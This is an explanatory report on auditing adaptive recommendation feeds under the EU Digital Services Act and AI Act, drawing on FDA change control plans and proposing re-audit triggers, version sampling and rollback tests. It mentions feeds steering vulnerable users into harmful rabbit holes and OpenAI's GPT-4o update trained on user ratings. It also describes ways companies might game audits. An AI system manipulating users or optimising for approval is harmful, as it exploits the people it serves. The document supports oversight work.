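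The auditor must be independent of the company. For example, her firm must not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous year, and her fee must not depend on the result. For each duty, she gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion. The company later publishes the report but may remove confidential parts.

Article 40 is the most promising route for the experiments and log analyses described earlier because it lets a researcher choose her own question. She applies to the regulator in the country where the platform is established. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish her results free of charge. In July 2025 the Commission adopted a delegated act that sets out the procedure, and it took effect that October. The act's examples of data that researchers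 may request include the histories of what individuals saw and did, the data used to personalise recommendations, and A/B test results. The right covers only existing data, so a researcher can request the results of a past holdout but cannot make the company run a new one.

An ordinary user cannot order an audit. He can complain to a regulator or go to court, and either may lead to an investigation.

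### What the first audits checked

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines four of the first audit reports, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The paper compares how the auditors checked three duties: giving users control over recommendations, not showing minors advertisements based on profiling, and not targeting advertisements by sensitive traits such as health or religion.

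The auditors' methods differed so much that their results are hard to compare. To assess users' control over recommendations, YouTube's auditors compared the output before and after they changed the settings, while the auditors of Facebook and Instagram confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach. YouTube's auditors also wrote that they had validated how the company tells minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures. Meta's auditors accepted users' stated ages.

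YouTube's auditors checked that advertisers could not select sensitive traits, and TikTok's auditors checked that the system blocked forbidden keywords related to such traits. Neither test would show whether an advertising system reaches people with those traits indirectly. For example, a system that learned to show an advertisement to everyone who watches videos about insulin would pass both tests.

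TikTok's auditors were the most candid, writing that they could not determine whether the feed had responded properly to users' choices throughout the period because they did not have evidence on all the changes TikTok had made. Peter Chapman's 2025 analysis for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, quotes the same audit as finding that the options did alter the feed. Both statements can be true, because a test can show that an option worked that day without showing that it worked throughout the period.

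TikTok's auditors gave negative conclusions where they admitted such limits, while other platforms' auditors faced similar difficulties but gave positive ones. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain better tests. But if the pattern is real, auditors have an incentive to claim more than they know.

Chapman attributes part of the problem to definitions. The Act does not define "directly and easily accessible", for example, so companies used their own definitions. For Snap, "easily accessible" meant available to all users. Pinterest described a pop-up on its home page followed by a setting two clicks away. TikTok's definition is blacked out in the public report. An auditor who accepts such a definition is partly checking whether the company did what it says it did. X's auditors cut back their planned tests because the necessary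 experts were unavailable.

Chapman regards the YouTube audit as the most robust study of users' control because it examined what the recommender actually did. Solarova and colleagues object that it did not measure how much the settings changed the recommendations. An auditor could address this by comparing twin accounts against a noise floor, as in the outside measurements of adaptation.

The Commission's rules allow such tests. According to the text on Eurlexa, a website that reproduces EU law, audit evidence includes data from IT systems, interviews and "testing performed". Evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but the rules set no thresholds. Relying on the company's own account can be risky. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

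One recommendation is to add sock-puppet tests that run for weeks. For example, an auditor would compare the advertisements that minors and adults receive, and conclude that a platform profiles minors unless minors see significantly fewer advertisements matching their interests. This rule would often wrongly conclude that a platform profiles minors, because a small test rarely finds a significant difference even when one exists. It could also clear a platform that profiles minors but shows them few advertisements. The auditor would do better to compare minors with different interests and estimate how closely their advertisements follow those interests.

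### The cases against TikTok and YouTube

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. Two years later, it published its preliminary findings in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). It said that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender could lead to compulsive use, and that TikTok had not properly assessed this risk. It also said that TikTok had ignored indicators such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it, and that TikTok's time limits were too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

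In November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* addressed the algorithm itself. The more a person watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends, which the Commission considers harmful to vulnerable people. The Society for Computers and Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains that the Commission believes viewing time affects recommendations more than the "not interested" button does. The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users say they want, and test the algorithm regularly.

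In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) explains that the November findings rest on Articles 34 and 35, so the Commission has to show that TikTok's assessment and safeguards were inadequate, not that the feed changed anybody's preferences. The Commission's February findings drew on TikTok's internal documents and data, published research and interviews with experts, and its announcement mentions no experiment with TikTok's users. This evidence may be enough to establish a breach, but an auditor should not cite it as a measurement of the feed's effect.

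The duty to write risk assessments seems to have helped the investigators. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own assessments. Officials told journalists that they knew of no regulator that had previously taken such action against a recommender built on engagement.

Both sets of findings were still preliminary in late November 2026, and TikTok had not been fined, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026). TikTok can reply and offer changes. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A case can also end with a company promising changes. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that the Commission plans to close one case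 against Meta once the company has simplified its reporting forms.

Infobae also repeats an unnamed official's statement to Politico that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the feed without profiling. Some of the other 99.8% may never have noticed the option, and others may dislike that particular alternative, so the figure does not show that they prefer to be profiled.

EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), which the digital-rights association submitted to the Belgian regulator in March, argues that YouTube hides its option for recommendations without profiling. When EDRi tested the service in February, users could turn profiling off only by turning off their watch history. This took at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app, and none of the screens mentioned a recommender without profiling. Afterwards, the home page was blank except for an invitation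 to turn the history back on, which took two clicks.

EDRi's screenshots are good evidence about the menus but weaker evidence about the recommendations that still appear beside a video, which EDRi only presumes are free of profiling. YouTube's auditors had looked at the recommendations before and after turning profiling off. The audit and the complaint therefore cover different parts of the same duty, since an option that works well can still be almost impossible to find.

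It is unclear whether the Belgian regulator has acted on the complaint since March. EDRi also asked the regulator to refer the matter to the Commission. A court may act more quickly. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled for the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, which had sued Meta over how Facebook and Instagram present their alternative feeds. The court called the design a serious infringement of users' autonomy.

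### Changing systems under the EU's AI Act

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to be audited once a year, regardless of what changes in between. The EU's AI Act deals more directly with systems that keep learning, but its rules for them apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Parliament wanted to include the recommenders of large social media platforms, but the final law left them out. It includes systems that target job advertisements, evaluate job applicants or steer a pupil's learning.

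Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and learns from whom recruiters invite to interviews. If the software puts older applicants at the bottom, recruiters rarely see them or invite them, and the software learns to rank them low again. Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires developers to eliminate this kind of feedback loop or reduce it as far as possible. The article addresses biased outputs that become inputs, but it does not clearly cover a loop in which the software gradually changes what recruiters look for.

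Before selling a high-risk system, a company must show that the system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. For most of these systems, the company carries out this "conformity assessment" itself. It must do a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning does not count as substantial if the company determined the change in advance and described it in the original documentation.

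The exception is sensible, since a company could not repeat the whole assessment after every update. But its effect depends heavily on how precisely the company has to describe the changes. "The ranking will adapt to recruiters' decisions" would cover almost anything, whereas an auditor could check "The ranking may change, provided that the gap between age groups stays below 3 percentage points."

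Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan. Again the company monitors itself, although regulators can ask for the results.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

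Article 5 already applies, and it also covers feeds and assistants. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. A system's effect can be enough to break these rules, so a regulator need not prove intent.

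The words "would not otherwise have taken" require a comparison with what people would have done without the technique, which a randomised experiment can provide. The other conditions are harder to meet. For example, a feed that slowly makes a million people more inclined to bet may never lead any of them to an identifiable decision.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for approving changes in advance. Since 2022, American law has allowed the maker of a medical device to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without asking again. Under the agency's guidance on devices that use AI, first finalised in December 2024, a plan should have three parts.

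Take software that flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The maker would proceed as follows:

1. **Describe the permitted changes.** The plan lists a small number of specific changes, such as retraining on X-rays from more hospitals to reduce false alarms, or supporting another make of scanner. It states whether updates happen automatically or through staff, and whether every hospital gets the same version.
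2. **Fix the method for each change.** For every change, the maker explains how it will collect data and keep the test data separate from the training data, when and how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will release the update and inform users. The software might have to find at least 95% of collapsed lungs, for instance, and do no worse for women than for men.
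3. **Assess the effects.** The maker compares the device with and without each change, weighs benefits against risks, and considers how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes all of them.
4. **Apply the plan.** After authorisation, the maker retrains the software and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the maker can release it. If it fails, the maker records the failure and keeps the old version.
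5. **Return to the FDA for anything else.** Detecting pneumonia as well would change the device's intended use and need new approval. So, in general, would a change to the plan itself, such as lowering the 95% to 90%.

The third step addresses a weakness in how OpenAI handled the GPT-4o update, in which several changes had looked beneficial on their own. The fifth step prevents a maker from relaxing a test that the latest version of its system has just failed.

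The procedure is harder to apply to a feed for two reasons. Doctors can establish whether a lung had collapsed, but nobody has a comparable record of what a viewer truly prefers. A feed can also change its users, whereas a lung stays the same whatever the software learns. A plan for a feed therefore has to test what happens to users as well as how the model behaves. It also has to cover far more versions of the model.

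### A yearly audit of 1,750 versions

If a company releases an update after every pass of a five-hour loop, like Composer's, the number of versions in a year is:

365 × 24 / 5 = 1,752

The real number will be lower because some updates fail the company's tests. But an auditor who thoroughly examines one version may have seen less than 0.1% of what users received.

Suppose a fault appears in March and disappears a week later, affecting about 34 versions. An audit on one randomly chosen day would have a 2% chance of falling in that week, and 12 evenly spaced audits would have a 23% chance. Weekly tests would catch the fault if the test always detects it.

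The auditor could also ask the company to save every version so that she can test a random sample. If 58 versions all pass, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the year's versions had the fault. The fault could still have been present on as many as 18 days. To lower that limit to one week, she would have to test nearly 150 versions.

Sampling in this way would have helped TikTok's auditors, who had to judge a whole period without evidence on all the changes. But this method treats versions as separate products, so it can miss slow drift over hundreds of updates. The auditor must therefore also compare each version with the one she approved, and measure the effect on people who have used all of them.

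### A rule for when to audit again

A workable rule combines the FDA's approach with the measurements from earlier in the audit. The company and the auditor agree on a permitted range when the auditor approves the system, and leaving that range triggers a new audit. The figures below are invented for a video feed:

| What to measure | How often | Permitted range | If the feed leaves the range |
|---|---|---|---|
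| Feedback signals and their weights in the objective | Every version | No new signals; no weight changes by more than a tenth | Hold the update until an auditor has reviewed it |
| How much a test account's feed changes after it finishes ten videos on one topic | Every version | Within 5 points of the approved version | Confirm on new accounts, then roll back |
| Viewing after midnight, compared with the holdout | Weekly | At most 1 point above the gap at approval | Confirm on other users, then roll back |
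| Choices from a neutral menu, compared with the holdout | Quarterly | A gap of at most 3 points on any sensitive topic | Roll back and repeat the full audit |

Some events should trigger a new audit whatever the measurements show. These include extending the feed to children, giving it a new kind of memory, and receiving a cluster of serious complaints. The approval should also expire after a fixed time, because the agreed measures may miss something. Under the rule on signals, OpenAI's decision to train GPT-4o on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have required a review before launch.

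The neutral-menu comparison needs a holdout, a group that never receives the adaptive feed. A simple fixed rule for this group, such as showing the videos that the holdout itself finished most often that week, would work for longer than freezing the approved version, because an old ranking model has no information about new videos.

The company should maintain a permanent group of users without the adaptive feed. Each month, it could assign a small random share of new users to the group and release most of them after a year. To measure slower effects, a few volunteers could stay longer and be compared with a randomly chosen group of equally willing people who keep the adaptive feed.

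**Repeated tests.** Testing 1,752 versions at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 88 false alarms a year even if nothing had changed. Dividing the 5% by 1,752, known as a Bonferroni correction, solves this, but the auditor would then need about three times as many users or test accounts to detect the same effect. Testing in two stages can be cheaper. The company screens every version at the 1% level and repeats each positive result with new accounts at the 0.1% level. The expected number of false alarms that survive both stages is:

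1,752 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.02 a year

Staff would still have to look into 18 false alarms from the screening. The auditor should also keep the test topics secret and replace them regularly. Otherwise the company will, perhaps without meaning to, select versions that do well on those topics.

The quarterly test needs a different standard because it decides whether the approval continues. If the company only had to avoid a significant result, it could pass by testing very few people. It should instead have to show that the gap is within the range, with the upper end of the 95% confidence interval below 3 points. Suppose the adaptive group chooses betting videos 1.5 points more often than the holdout. With 10,000 people in each group, the upper end is about 2.7 points and the feed passes. With only 1,000, the interval is so wide that the feed would fail even if there were no gap, which gives the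 company a reason to run a large enough test.

The company being audited must not be able to repeat a failed test until it passes. A feed whose true gap is exactly 3 points has a 2.5% chance of passing a single test, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of ten.

To be able to roll back the system, the company keeps the last version that passed its tests, including the objective, ranking model and user profiles. Restoring only the weights would leave in place whatever the system had stored about people. The company should also rehearse the rollback. If it tests weekly and can roll back within a day, a fault detected by the first test after it appears reaches users for at most eight days.

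The experiment on X suggests that a rollback does not undo the effects on users. After a serious fault, the company should therefore keep comparing the affected users with the holdout and offer to reset their profiles.

### Cost, secrecy, privacy and audits as cover

The quarterly test would take 80,000 short surveys a year, or about 2,700 hours of users' time at two minutes each. A platform with 45 million users can easily spread that out, but a company with 20,000 users could not run the test. Such a company would need a wider range or fewer topics, and its approval would have to state that smaller effects could have gone unnoticed. Exempting small companies altogether would be harder to defend where the possible harm is serious, as with an assistant for people in crisis.

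Companies also fear exposing trade secrets, because a ranking model's weights are valuable and spammers could exploit them. But most of the proposed rule concerns results, such as viewing after midnight, which reveal little about how the model works. The auditor needs to see the signals and their weights, but the public only needs to know whether they stayed in range. Under Article 40, a platform can ask the regulator to amend a researcher's request that endangers trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data.

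Privacy is a more serious objection, because an audit that protects users may require a lot of information about them, such as viewing histories, which can reveal a person's illness or sexuality. The auditor can often work inside the company's secure system and take away only totals for large groups. Saved versions can also undo deletions. If a user asks the company to delete her data in May, a rollback in June to the April version would bring back what the model had learned from it. The company should keep old versions only as long as it needs them for rollback and auditing. When it restores a profile, it should also apply any deletions requested since that version was saved, although removing one person's influence from a model's weights is much harder.

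The last objection is that companies will use audits as cover, since a favourable report can reassure users and regulators even if the auditor only looked at screenshots. Solarova and colleagues point out that platforms choose and pay their own auditors, who may hesitate to upset a client. They mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors as possible remedies. A public body could also assign the auditor and collect the fee. The company would then have no say in who audits it, but the shortage of experts that delayed the audit of X would remain.

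A company can also hide problems by setting the permitted range so wide that the feed could never leave it. The auditor can test for this before she agrees to the range. She has the company build a version of the feed with a known fault, such as ranking videos much higher if they keep people watching after midnight, and run it in a simulation or with informed volunteers. If the faulty version stays within the range, the range is too wide.
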